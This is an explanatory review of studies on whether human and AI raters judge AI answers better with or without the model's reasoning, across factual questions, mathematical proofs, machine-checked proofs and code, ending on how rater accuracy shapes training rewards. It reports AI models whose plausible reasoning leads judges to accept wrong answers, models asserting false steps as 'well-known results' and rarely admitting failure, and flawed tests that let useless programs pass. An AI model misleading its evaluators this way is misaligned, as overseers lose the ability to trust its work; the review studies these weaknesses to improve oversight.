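Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for traces. Total acceptance rose from 57% to 65%, but the whole increase came from correct answers. One-sided explanations fit the description a little better, although they also raised acceptance more for correct answers (by 14 percentage points) than for wrong ones (by 4).

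The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% when participants saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with each kind of reasoning. The researchers attribute the higher answer-only figure to participants' limited knowledge, but they had deliberately recruited people with limited knowledge for all five groups. They also say that only the two-sided arguments led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary did both too, by smaller margins.

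Better evidence for their view comes from asking participants after each verdict whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The paper reports the results as percentages, which convert to whole numbers of verdicts.

| Reasoning shown | Did it help? | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full trace | Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 0.04 |
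| Full trace | No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 0.30 |
| For and against | Yes | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 0.27 |
| For and against | No | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 | 0.02 |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, while those who didn't find it helpful rejected most of the wrong answers. So a trace could be persuasive and still carry information, perhaps because some readers took a confusing trace as a sign of a bad answer. With the two-sided arguments, by contrast, people judged best when they found the arguments helpful. This is possibly because the case against a correct answer often has to be vague, as in the integral example, while the case against a wrong answer can point to a real mistake. The groups are small, though, and some people may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

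The full trace and the two-sided arguments gave the same $J$. Compared with raters who saw the answer alone, those who saw the trace accepted about 15 more of every 100 correct answers. Those who saw the two-sided arguments accepted about 7 more of every 100 correct answers and about 7 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. The trace would therefore suit someone who mainly wants correct work to get credit, and the arguments someone who mainly fears wrong answers.

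People's opinion of a display was a poor guide to how well they judged with it. They called the trace helpful 56.5% of the time, against 83.0% for the one-sided explanation, yet $J$ was if anything higher with the trace. In user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated R1's raw traces the least interpretable of four kinds of reasoning, below summaries and after-the-fact explanations. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that most research has assessed reasoning methods by criteria such as accuracy and coherence, which don't establish whether a given way of presenting the reasoning helps people evaluate the answer.

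### AI judges with and without the reasoning

AI judges are cheaper to test than people, so the samples can be larger. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers to factual questions and mathematics problems, with up to 500 questions from each dataset. The judges saw each question and answer with or without the reasoning that the answering model had produced before its answer.

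The judges had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning of their own, so a judge that saw only a number had little chance to work the problem out. They also had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection, even though it was often the honest reply when a judge saw only the answer.

The paper's error figures need converting. It calls one of them "overconfidence" and defines it as the proportion of incorrect answers that a judge accepts. It calls the other "conservativeness" and defines it as the proportion of correct answers that a judge rejects. But the published numbers are shares of all answers, because together with the rate of agreement with the truth they add up to 100%. With base rate $b$,

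$$\text{false acceptance rate}=\frac{\text{overconfidence}}{1-b},\qquad \text{correct acceptance rate}=1-\frac{\text{conservativeness}}{b}.$$

The conversion makes a large difference. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the small model Qwen3-8B gave 470 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. It then judged 75.2% of these answers correctly without the reasoning and 94.6% with it, which looks like a large improvement.

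Without the reasoning, however, the judge accepted 358 of the 470 correct answers (76%) and 12 of the 30 wrong ones (40%), for a $J$ of 0.36. With the reasoning, it accepted 469 of the correct answers and 26 of the wrong ones, and $J$ fell to 0.13. It was accepting nearly every answer, and accepting all of them would have given 94.0% agreement on this set.

Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on the share of answers that are correct. When shown the reasoning, the judge accepted 24 percentage points more of the correct answers and 47 points more of the wrong ones, so showing the reasoning increases agreement only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones by about two to one. If the judge had the same acceptance rates on harder problems where only 20% of answers were correct, showing the reasoning would cut agreement from 63% to 31%.

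The two false acceptance rates are rough because they are based on only 30 wrong answers. The direction of the change is more certain, because the paper's breakdown of revised verdicts implies that the judge switched from rejecting to accepting 15 wrong answers after seeing the reasoning, and from accepting to rejecting only one. $J$ fell by 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.10.

For a more balanced test, Tu and colleagues drew 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to competition-level problems from the MATH500 collection. The table includes these results and others from the paper, all converted to the same measures. "NQ" stands for Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions.

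| Questions | Answers from | Judge | Correct / wrong accepted, answer alone | $J$ | Correct / wrong accepted, with reasoning | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH500, balanced | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 89% / 53% | 0.36 | 100% / 84% | 0.16 |
| MATH500, balanced | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 94% / 34% | 0.60 | 100% / 87% | 0.13 |
| MATH500, balanced | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 93% / 1% | 0.91 | 89% / 9% | 0.80 |
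| NQ | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% / 45% | 0.46 | 75% / 23% | 0.52 |
| NQ | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% / 29% | 0.62 | 56% / 8% | 0.48 |
| NQ | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 94% / 17% | 0.77 | 97% / 87% | 0.09 |
| NQ | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% / 12% | 0.80 | 78% / 63% | 0.15 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 66% / 23% | 0.43 | 98% / 73% | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% / 14% | 0.44 | 88% / 27% | 0.61 |

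The balanced set had as many wrong answers as correct ones. On this set, agreement for Qwen3-8B fell from 67.9% to 57.9% when the model was given the reasoning, reversing the apparent gain on GSM8K.

Stronger judges, by contrast, became stricter when they saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning on factual questions, where only 23% of its answers were correct. Tu and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.1, whose agreement rose from 63% to 76%, as a strong judge that made good use of reasoning. But its $J$ rose only from 0.46 to 0.52, so most of the gain in agreement came from rejecting more answers on a set where most were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement also rose, from 76% to 84%, but its $J$ fell. It rejected 44% of the correct answers after reading the reasoning, up from 9%. Flawed reasoning can accompany a correct answer, as Tu and colleagues point out, and a judge who sees the flaws can then mark the answer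 down.

Reasoning from a stronger model had a much more worrying effect. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Claude's rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer. If so, showing reasoning to a judge may become riskier as the models that write it improve, unless judges improve too.

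In the GSM8K results with the same answering model, GPT-4o and Claude rejected far more correct answers when the reasoning was hidden. GPT-4o rejected 163 of the 478 correct answers to these school problems without the reasoning but only 9 with it. Claude rejected 204 without it and 56 with it, and its $J$ rose to 0.61 with the reasoning. Its $J$ is uncertain because only 22 answers in this set were wrong, of which Claude accepted 3 without the reasoning and 6 with it, but the gain in correct answers accepted is not in doubt.

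A judge with time to work through a school problem would probably have solved it and recognised the correct answer, so the experiment overstates the value of seeing the reasoning on easy mathematics. It may be a better guide to problems that judges can't solve even with plenty of time, because there too they have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Some of the published rows also contain errors. For example, on one set of factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance figures are identical to those of the much smaller Llama3-8B and don't match Sonnet's reported agreement, so they can't be converted.

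Tu and colleagues also tested which features of the reasoning influenced the judges. For a set of factual answers, 44.8% of them correct, they began the reasoning with four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate dropped from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. When the statements came at the end instead, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of the answers. The judges were responding at least partly to how smoothly the reasoning read, so they could easily reject a correct answer because its reasoning was untidy.

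### When raters have the evidence in front of them

In the studies covered so far, raters without the reasoning had only the question, the answer and their own knowledge. In the multimodal study by Cai and colleagues, the 14 AI judges always saw the image that the question was about, so they could check the answer against it even without the reasoning. The test material included medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. The main set had 84 correct answers and 96 wrong ones.

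Showing these judges a plain explanation left their average $J$ almost unchanged (0.17 instead of 0.19), and so did showing the reasoning produced along with the answer. In signal-detection terms, their cut-off moved towards acceptance. When a plain explanation was hidden, they caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected 23% of the correct ones, up from 13%. Whether to show the explanation therefore depends on which error does more harm and how common wrong answers are.

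Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority, and on average these worked no better than an ordinary explanation of about 90 words. However, generic text not specific to the question made judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter. Judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation accompanied them, and 10% when the generic text did.

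Judges were only partly protected from persuasive explanations when they could answer the question themselves. On 70 easy questions, the judges' own answers were right 93% of the time. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when no explanation was shown and 77% when a persuasive one was. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions to the general pattern in the main set. They rejected more wrong answers with plain explanations than without, and their $J$ rose from 0.52 to 0.57 and from 0.06 to 0.22, respectively. Averages over many judges may therefore not show how any one judge behaves.

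The researchers also tried to correct the leniency by changing the judges' instructions. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to be conservative or to work out their own answer first, but the effect varied widely. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for one model and lowered it by one point for another, so anyone using such an instruction would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

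In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about short passages. Everyone could read the passage, including the control groups that got no explanation. According to one passage, Genghis Khan received the title Khagan only after his death. Asked which title he received posthumously, the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", a phrase that also appears in the passage. A careful reader could find the mistake without an explanation.

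Each person judged four correct and four wrong answers, so $J$ is twice the share of right verdicts, minus one. The study used one set of questions for written explanations and another for highlighted passages.

| Questions | Explanation | Right verdicts | $J$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Set for written explanations | None | 87 of 120 | 0.45 |
| Set for written explanations | Written by people | 92 of 120 | 0.53 |
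| Set for written explanations | Written by ChatGPT | 81 of 120 | 0.35 |
| Set for highlighting | None | 95 of 120 | 0.58 |
| Set for highlighting | Words highlighted by people | 92 of 128 | 0.44 |
| Set for highlighting | Words highlighted by the better of two automatic methods | 97 of 120 | 0.62 |

People without an explanation did about as well as those with the best ones. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the study can't establish that ChatGPT's explanations did harm. It also gives no sign that hiding them would have made people do worse. Across all the groups, people accepted 95% of the correct answers, but they also accepted 48% of the wrong ones. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, which is to be expected when half its answers are wrong.

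Even the groups without explanations had a $J$ of 0.45 or more, compared with 0.06 for the people who saw only the answers to exam problems. The tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that raters who have the evidence themselves lose little when the explanation is hidden.

A passage can still be hard to use if the relevant facts are scattered through it. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) trained a model to select the part of a passage that supports its answer and to add notes in square brackets. Asked who revived a young man called Eshmun, the model selected a sentence about "the grieving goddess" and added her name, Astarte, from elsewhere in the passage. Raters judged 470 answers, half of them correct. All raters had the full passage, and some also saw the selected text, with or without the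 notes. Eisenstein and colleagues report that this extra material helped raters judge answers quickly and accurately. Unlike a free-standing explanation, a selected sentence directs raters to the passage, where they can check whether it supports the answer.

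## What is lost in mathematics, in proofs and in code

Mathematics and programming tasks rarely come with a passage to check an answer against. Without the model's reasoning, the material a rater has to judge depends on the kind of task. For a problem with a short answer, she has a number or a formula and perhaps a reference answer. For a proof, she has only the claim that the theorem is true, while for code she still has the program.

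### Short answers in mathematics

Marking a short answer against a reference has become easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests AI models on mathematics, including questions taken from new research papers. A conventional program used to compare the models' formulas with the reference answers, but it became unreliable as the problems got harder, so an AI judge replaced it in August 2026. The judge does not require the reasoning behind an answer, and its verdict matched the true label for 99.65% of responses across all the earlier editions of the research questions.

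Checking the final answer against a reference answer can't show whether the model had a valid argument. A model may guess a formula from a few small cases, or make two mistakes that cancel out, and still get full credit.

To find out how often this happens, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people read the arguments behind correct answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 solutions by six models to 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. For one part of the corpus, the researchers took 112 MathArena problems that have a final answer, kept only the solutions that got it right, and had the judges decide whether each proof was valid.

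Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer scores on these problems. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The paper also reports that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all its answers or only the right ones. Either way, roughly three to four in ten of o3's right answers lacked a valid proof. A rater with only the final answers and an answer key would have judged the two models about equally good.

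*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison on research-level mathematics. Mathematicians write the problems and mark the models' full solutions from 0 to 3. Many problems also have follow-up questions with short answers that a program can mark. One problem asks for a closed formula for the number of stable graphs (objects from algebraic geometry) with genus $g$ and exactly three edges. The follow-ups ask for the number when $g$ is 3, 8 and 10,000. One model found a closed formula and got 3 out of 3. Another submitted a formula that still required adding up terms from 1 to $g$, and got 2. A correct formula of either kind produces all three numbers, so the follow-up answers don't show which kind a model found.

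GPT-5.4, the best model in the published results, completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems and scored 75% on the follow-up questions. Part of this 26-point gap may come from the choice of problems rather than the stricter marking, because the two figures cover different sets of problems. The 75% covers the 40 problems that have follow-ups. The 49% covers 62 problems on which mathematicians had graded at least four models. They had marked only 39 of GPT-5.4's solutions, so a statistical model estimated the missing marks from each problem's difficulty and GPT-5.4's other results.

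The correlation of 0.51 between follow-up scores and the mathematicians' marks also comes from those 40 problems. It means that one score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch is noise in the marks, since mathematicians who graded the same solution gave identical marks only 56.2% of the time (and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time).

How serious the hidden errors are depends on what counts as an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions by three recent models to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. In eight of these, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before the end. Another seven contained a false side remark, and seven contained a calculation slip that didn't affect what the question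 asked for. The main argument failed in only two. In one of them, the question asked how many of a certain set of eigenvalues lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the eigenvalues were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Its count was still right because both are below 14.

Older models did much worse. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from Olympiad shortlists. When OpenAI's o1 gave a right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was zero. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of AI judges read Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to problems from a 2026 school competition. Solutions with a right answer had an average of 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 for those with a wrong answer. The problems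 and marking standards differ too much for these figures to measure a trend, but they suggest that a right answer is now better evidence of a sound argument than it used to be.

A bad argument behind a correct answer matters when people use the AI's score to measure mathematical ability, or plan to reuse the method on another problem. Someone who only needs the answer loses nothing if the argument is bad.

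Giving the rater both the reasoning and the reference answer doesn't necessarily solve this. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI judges whether each physics solution contained an error. Converted to the measure used here, the judges' average $J$ rose from 0.27 without the reference answer to 0.59 with it. But rejecting every solution whose final answer differed from the reference, without reading the reasoning, would have given a $J$ of 0.78. Among solutions with a right answer, where comparing final answers can't reveal errors, the judges' $J$ rose only from 0.17 to 0.19.

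The researchers then gave seven of the judges a false reference that agreed with the solution's own wrong answer. The share of flawed solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference. Claude Fable 5, the best of the seven without a reference, flagged 83% of these solutions with no reference and only 19% with the false one. Wrong references also occur outside the experiment. Of 99 physics questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

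A rater who can't solve a problem and has no reference answer can judge a solution only by its derivation. The high-school graduates who saw only the answers to exam problems were raters of this kind, and without the derivations they did little better than chance.

### Proofs

A problem that begins "prove that" states its own conclusion. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that, for any fixed positive integers $k$ and $d$, all the digits of $n^k$ written in base $2n$ are greater than $d$ for every large enough odd $n$. Every attempt ends with that same statement. If raters see only the ending, correct and incorrect attempts look identical, so a rater must accept both at the same rate and $J$ is 0.

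The rater is left with only the model's claim to have a proof, which in 2025 was very weak evidence that the proof was correct. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues looked at more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the model admitted that it couldn't solve the problem, nearly all of them by o3.

Some newer models are far more candid about not having a proof. In MathArena's BrokenArXiv test, models are told to try to prove statements that recent research has refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge needn't follow the mathematics. On the August 2026 edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. 77 identified the statement as false, and the other 91 reported failing to find a proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that every open-weight model still scored worse than a model that always abstained would have.

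A claim from a candid model deserves more trust, but BrokenArXiv tests only false statements, and a model can still write a broken proof of a true one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so a rater who saw only the eleven theorems and believed them would have been right, but would not have known that the first versions failed to prove them.

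### How experts and AI graders mark proofs

For the Open Proof Corpus, judges saw each problem, an anonymised proof and, where one existed, an official solution. Written guidelines set out how many small omissions a correct proof could contain. Judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave reasons, but could abstain if the proof was too convoluted to follow. After several hundred proofs, they also began to receive an AI-written list of possible flaws in each proof, without a verdict, which they said helped them find errors.

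Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability $p$, independently of the other, then

$$0.904=(1-p)^2+p^2,$$

which gives $p\approx5\%$. Independence is doubtful, though. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough to escape one expert is more likely than most to escape the next. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher.

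Competitions usually award partial marks. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade 435 AI solutions from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme for each problem. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Its scheme gives

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case,
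- 2 for showing that two related polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same position,
- 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and
- 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct.

A proof in which that last argument is flawed gets at most 5 points, and only naming the relevant theorems earns none. Experts could give equivalent credit for a different method. When more than one expert marked a solution, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Every line of the scheme refers to a step, so a grader who can't see the steps can't award any points.

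AI graders came close to people on the simpler task of deciding whether a proof is correct. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, 36% of them correct, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. That is about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. Adding the official solution made little difference to most of the AI graders. Almost all the models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than they judged other models' proofs.

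*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on three collections of Olympiad-level proofs. Averaged over the prompts tried, balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of right verdicts on correct and on flawed proofs) ranged from 76.6% for the small model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or a $J$ of 0.53 to 0.75. Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's wording. One prompt that demanded strict checking of each step cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, mainly because the model then rejected many correct proofs.

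AI graders do worse at awarding partial marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to six Olympiad problems, where the errors should reduce the mark by a known number of points. They measured agreement on marks using a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large differences more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76. The AI models stayed below 0.70 when given an official solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 with neither. The test had only 48 solutions, and errors that people insert may differ from those that models make unprompted.

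Without a marking scheme, the graders in Ma and colleagues' study were also too generous. On a 7-point scale, o3's average error was 0.96 points with the scheme and a reference solution and 1.68 points with neither. With neither, o3 overmarked by 0.92 points on average and DeepSeek R1 by 2.58. Graders can do well outside school competitions when they have a reference proof. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) cites one that had over 90% accuracy on 100 proofs in theoretical computer science with such a proof, but a new theorem comes with neither a reference proof nor a marking scheme.

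The errors that graders miss tend to be small and confidently worded. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false intermediate claim, every later step can be locally valid, so nothing on the surface shows that the proof has failed. The mathematicians who marked solutions for Schmitt and colleagues often found a single unjustified assumption or false claim that made the problem much easier. A model might present it as a "well-known result". Sometimes several models independently took the same shortcut, which could look like agreement to someone comparing their answers.

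Naik and colleagues describe two ways AI graders let such errors through. A grader may copy the flawed step word for word and approve it, or it may find a gap, fill it with its own argument, and credit the proof for that argument. The second failure resembles how Sun and colleagues' judges made up justifications for damaged steps. One prompt made use of these repairs: it had the grader repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Together, a set of 12 prompts caught nearly all of 140 known errors, while the strictest prompt alone caught 108. But some of the prompts, used alone, rejected more than a third of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore combined 12 runs and accepted a proof only if at least eight runs accepted it. On one of the collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

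Repeated checks can still miss serious errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted on a conjecture in representation theory. OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Graders can also give similar overall scores but disagree about the errors. In *GTBench* (2026), experts gave GPT-5 81% on a set of graduate-level graph theory proofs and an AI judge gave it 82%. But on some topics the experts and the judge disagreed about which kind of error was most common, possibly because the judge missed subtle mistakes in definitions.

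### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this uncertainty. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the system's axioms and the definitions in the file. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that within a day of the release of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own computers and several independently written checkers had accepted it, without a journal referee. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main mathematical library, certified that both the proof and the statement were correct.

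The formal statement had to be certified separately because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes that statement, not whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. One problem in MathArena's Lean test is to prove that there are infinitely many essentially different kissing arrangements of size 840 in 12 dimensions. In a kissing arrangement, equal balls all touch a central ball without overlapping. If the formal definition failed to forbid overlaps, any 840 equal balls touching the central one would qualify, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. That proof would be valid, but it would not establish the research result.

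A person therefore has to compare the formal statement, including every definition it uses, with the original claim. For MathArena's test, someone experienced in Lean does this before any model sees the question, and a separate tool prevents a model from changing the statement's meaning in its submission. The comparison takes expertise, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. A rater who has the statement, the definitions and the checker's result doesn't need the informal argument.

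A failed attempt at formalisation can also be informative. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that a machine check showed exactly where the proof in its author's long number theory paper stopped working. Still, the lack of a machine-checked proof is weak evidence against a result. The MathArena team chose 53 research statements partly because their proofs seemed feasible to formalise, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced a valid Lean proof 47.2% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. In the same month, GPT-6.1 Sol scored over 90% on MathArena's short-answer research questions, although those were different problems. A rater who accepted only machine-checked proofs would almost never accept a wrong one, provided she had checked the statements, but she would give no credit for correct proofs that a model could write only in ordinary language.

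### Code

A rater who sees only a program lacks the explanation of how it works, the tests that came with it and the reasons for its design, but she can still read and run it. How much she loses depends on how well people can judge code directly and how much explanations help them.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, could judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, so it can automatically test a program's output. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly. Most of the assertions had an explanatory comment, which could be exact, too strict, too loose or wrong.

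The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, for a $J$ of about 0.23. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience with programming, Python or assertions made people more accurate.

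Results varied widely between functions. One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1], but the incorrect assertion expected [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants caught this, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% caught the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one, so most participants did not accept correct work even though they could see all of it.

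Comments, even exact ones, gave no overall benefit. Participants were right 62.7% of the time without a comment and 54.3% of the time with one that was too loose, meaning that it left out part of what the assertion required. Their confidence rating rose from 3.99 to 4.25 with these loose comments. The drop in accuracy could be chance, but the rise in confidence was significant, and participants did significantly worse with loose comments than with exact ones. For short functions, then, raters appear to lose little when the explanation is hidden, and hiding it protects them from bad explanations. This may not hold for a program of many thousands of lines, which nobody can read in two minutes and where an explanation could at least help a reviewer decide where to look.

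In a smaller study, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in an AI's analyses of sales data without seeing its code. Participants read a description of the method and the results, which the researchers had checked against the code. A note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus, but participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between \$800 and \$1,200. Half the participants noticed that it had tried only \$1,000.

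A second survey showed 18 people the AI's method in separate steps. On the pricing task, eight of the nine who saw only the steps caught the flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives to each step. On some other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found more flaws, so this small study doesn't settle whether alternatives help. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the study also can't show how often such raters would accept correct work. It does suggest that an explanation is a poor substitute for the program. Participants noticed errors in the description more often than omissions, and no description could have revealed an error that existed only in the code.

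People mostly check AI-written code by running it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts by researchers of using AI to write code for their work. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher mentioned running the code to check it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Users who run a program can see whether it crashes and what it returns, but they can't tell whether the result is right unless they know what to expect. Scientists often write programs to get results they can't predict.

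### What incomplete tests let through

Tests compare a program's output with what it should be, but they can be incomplete or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues give an example with both problems. A function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. An AI wrote an assertion that passes if the function returns "false", or if the list contains two different values closer together than the threshold.

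The assertion therefore checks nothing when the function returns "false". It also ignores pairs of equal numbers, although two equal numbers are as close together as numbers can be. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives these verdicts:

| Program | List | Result | Is the result right? | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1.0, 1.2 | True | Yes | Passes |
| Correct program | 1.0, 1.0 | True | Yes | Fails |
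| Program that always returns "false" | 1.0, 1.2 | False | No | Passes |

A program that returns "false" for every list would pass this test on any input, and the correct program would fail it on a list whose only close numbers are equal. A rater who relied on the test could therefore accept the useless program and reject the correct one.

Even an accurate test covers only the inputs that someone tries. If a program fails on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ tests chosen at random is $(1-q)^n$. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 90% chance of passing ten such tests and about a 5% chance of passing 300. Random tests are even less likely to catch rare special cases. Suppose a program makes the same mistake as the assertion and ignores pairs of equal numbers. Exact repeats almost never occur in lists of random decimals, so the program could pass thousands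 of random tests and still fail on the list 1.0, 1.0.

A missing design note could matter here. A comment that the program assumes all the numbers are different would point a rater to the case the tests had skipped, and she could try it in seconds without having to trust the comment. Kaufman and colleagues tested comments that described what an assertion did, not what its author had assumed, so we can't tell from their results whether notes of this kind would help.

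### Where the loss is greatest

These studies give a rough idea of how much discrimination a rater loses in each kind of work. The AI graders of Olympiad proofs had a $J$ of 0.53 to 0.75 when they saw the argument. Without it they would have had 0, because all attempts at a proof end in the same statement. The programmers had a $J$ of about 0.25 without comments, assuming they saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, and comments didn't raise it. A short answer with a reliable reference gives a $J$ close to 1 with or without the reasoning, though some invalid arguments get credit. If there is no reference, the derivation may be all that a rater can check, and hiding it then loses nearly as much as hiding a proof. The raters and tasks were too different for exact comparison, but the loss is much larger for proofs than for short functions.

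Whether a rater can judge an answer on its own doesn't always depend on whether it is mathematics or code. A counterexample settles a mathematical question without an argument, as the three points did for the Jacobian conjecture, but some programs are as hard to judge as a theorem without a proof. If a model writes a program that supposedly always finds the shortest delivery route through 500 towns, a rater can run it and confirm that the route visits every town. To know that no shorter route exists, she needs the argument for why the method works, or some other proof that the route can't be improved.

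## What the ratings then teach the model

Suppose a model writes a program that finds the shortest route through 500 towns, but the rater rejects it because they can't rule out a shorter route. In a test, the model would lose a point, but in training the rejection also makes the model slightly less likely to write similar programs in future. One wrong verdict among thousands does little damage. The difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers matters more.

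### The reward for being right

An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so a correct answer earns $J$ more than a wrong one on average. This gap does not depend on how generous the rater is. It is 0.1 for a rater who accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, and also for a rater who accepts 20% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what repeated training does with such a gap. They studied GRPO, a widely used training algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how much the rewards vary. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

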